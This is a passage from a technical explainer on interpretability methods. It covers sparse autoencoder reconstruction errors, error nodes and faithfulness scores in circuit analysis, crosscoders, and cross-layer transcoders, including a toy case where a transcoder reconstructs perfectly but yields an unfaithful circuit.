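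The gains were clearer in Gemma 2 9B, where the experiments replaced four to seven layers with an L0 of 160 at each. When the replacements were applied in sequence, loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs. Even the increase with ReSAEs is severe, because it multiplies perplexity by two to three.

Comparing at equal L0 per layer also favours ReSAEs somewhat. A ReSAE reconstruction at the fourth layer adds up active latents from all four layers, four times as many as the ordinary SAE uses there. It also passes the latents from earlier layers through dense matrices, which L0 does not count, just as it does not count the skip connections in transcoders.

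### Keeping the error as part of the circuit

Circuit researchers can avoid the damage altogether by adding each SAE's error back:

**x** = **x̂** + **ε**

The activation is then exact, so the delta loss is zero no matter how many SAEs are inserted. The unexplained part **ε** becomes a node in the circuit alongside the latents, and researchers can measure how much of the model's behaviour depends on it.

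*Sparse Feature Circuits* uses this method to study how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs. It compares pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and scores the model by the difference in log probability between "is" and "are". A node's importance is the change in this score when the node takes its value from the other prompt. The paper uses gradients to estimate the importance of many nodes at once, and includes in the circuit the nodes above a chosen threshold.

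A small error can still be an important node. In the earlier example of the vector (4, 3, 2), suppose latents are active for the first two coordinates only, so the error is (0, 0, 2). If the score rises by 0.1 per unit of each of the first two coordinates and 0.5 per unit of the third, the latents contribute 0.4 and 0.3 and the error contributes 1.0. The error has 14% of the vector's squared length but 59% of its effect on the score. The SAE errors in *Sparse Feature Circuits* accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

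To test a circuit, the paper replaces every node outside it with its average value and measures how much of the score survives:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* is the average score, and the empty circuit has every node replaced. SAE circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of it. The comparison favors the SAEs, because one error node is an entire vector and can contain any number of features. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely reduced performance, and no number of latents could fully restore it. Removing the error nodes for MLP and attention outputs reduced performance less, which is consistent with the lower delta losses at these sites.

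Error nodes therefore leave the model's behavior unchanged and show where the explanation is incomplete, but they don't explain what is missing. The paper reports that circuits from better SAEs relied less on error nodes. Karvonen expects KL fine-tuning to reduce this reliance too, but did not test it on circuits.

### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Another response to errors in many separate dictionaries is to train a crosscoder, a single dictionary that reconstructs the activations of several layers from a shared set of latents. A feature that persists through the model then needs only one latent. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on four layers of each Gemma 3 model, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Each latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and later ones, so it cannot use information the model has not yet computed. They report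 no fidelity scores for these crosscoders.

A cross-layer transcoder does the same for MLPs. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. In the notation of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the prediction for layer ℓ is

**ŷ**^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) **a**^ℓ′

where **a**^ℓ′ holds the latent values at layer ℓ′ and the sum runs over all layers up to ℓ. The number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. A model with 17 MLPs needs 17 × 18/2 = 153 of them, compared with 17 for separate transcoders.

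Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions and left the attention layers running normally. With the largest transcoder, which had about 10 million latents, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of latents, did worse. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, because it has many easy tokens. They still describe a significant gap from the original model and note that errors can compound across layers.

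For this reason they don't trace circuits in that version, which Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the full replacement model. Goodfire contrasts it with a local replacement model, which adds each reconstruction error back and keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values for one prompt. The local model's output on that prompt matches the original model's exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the circuit is right. A better test is to change a latent and check whether the original model responds as the circuit predicts. In Ameisen and colleagues' experiments it generally did, with some deviations.

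The LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a cross-layer transcoder that has perfect reconstruction but gives the wrong circuit. The researchers built a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so a circuit traced through them would miss the second step.

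The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty depends on the length of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a concatenated length of √2, or about 1.41. Two latents with the same value that each write one of those vectors have a total length of 2, so the penalty is lower for one early latent than for an early and a late one.

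Evidence from real language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while jointly trained single-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, whereas Gemma Scope's single-layer transcoders contributed at every depth. Different teams trained these two sets, so other training differences may partly explain the contrast.

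Penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately would remove the reduction in the penalty, but a commenter who tried this on Qwen3 models saw little change in how the active latents were spread across layers. Another commenter suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than true and false, where a lookup table and the original two-step computation should give different answers.
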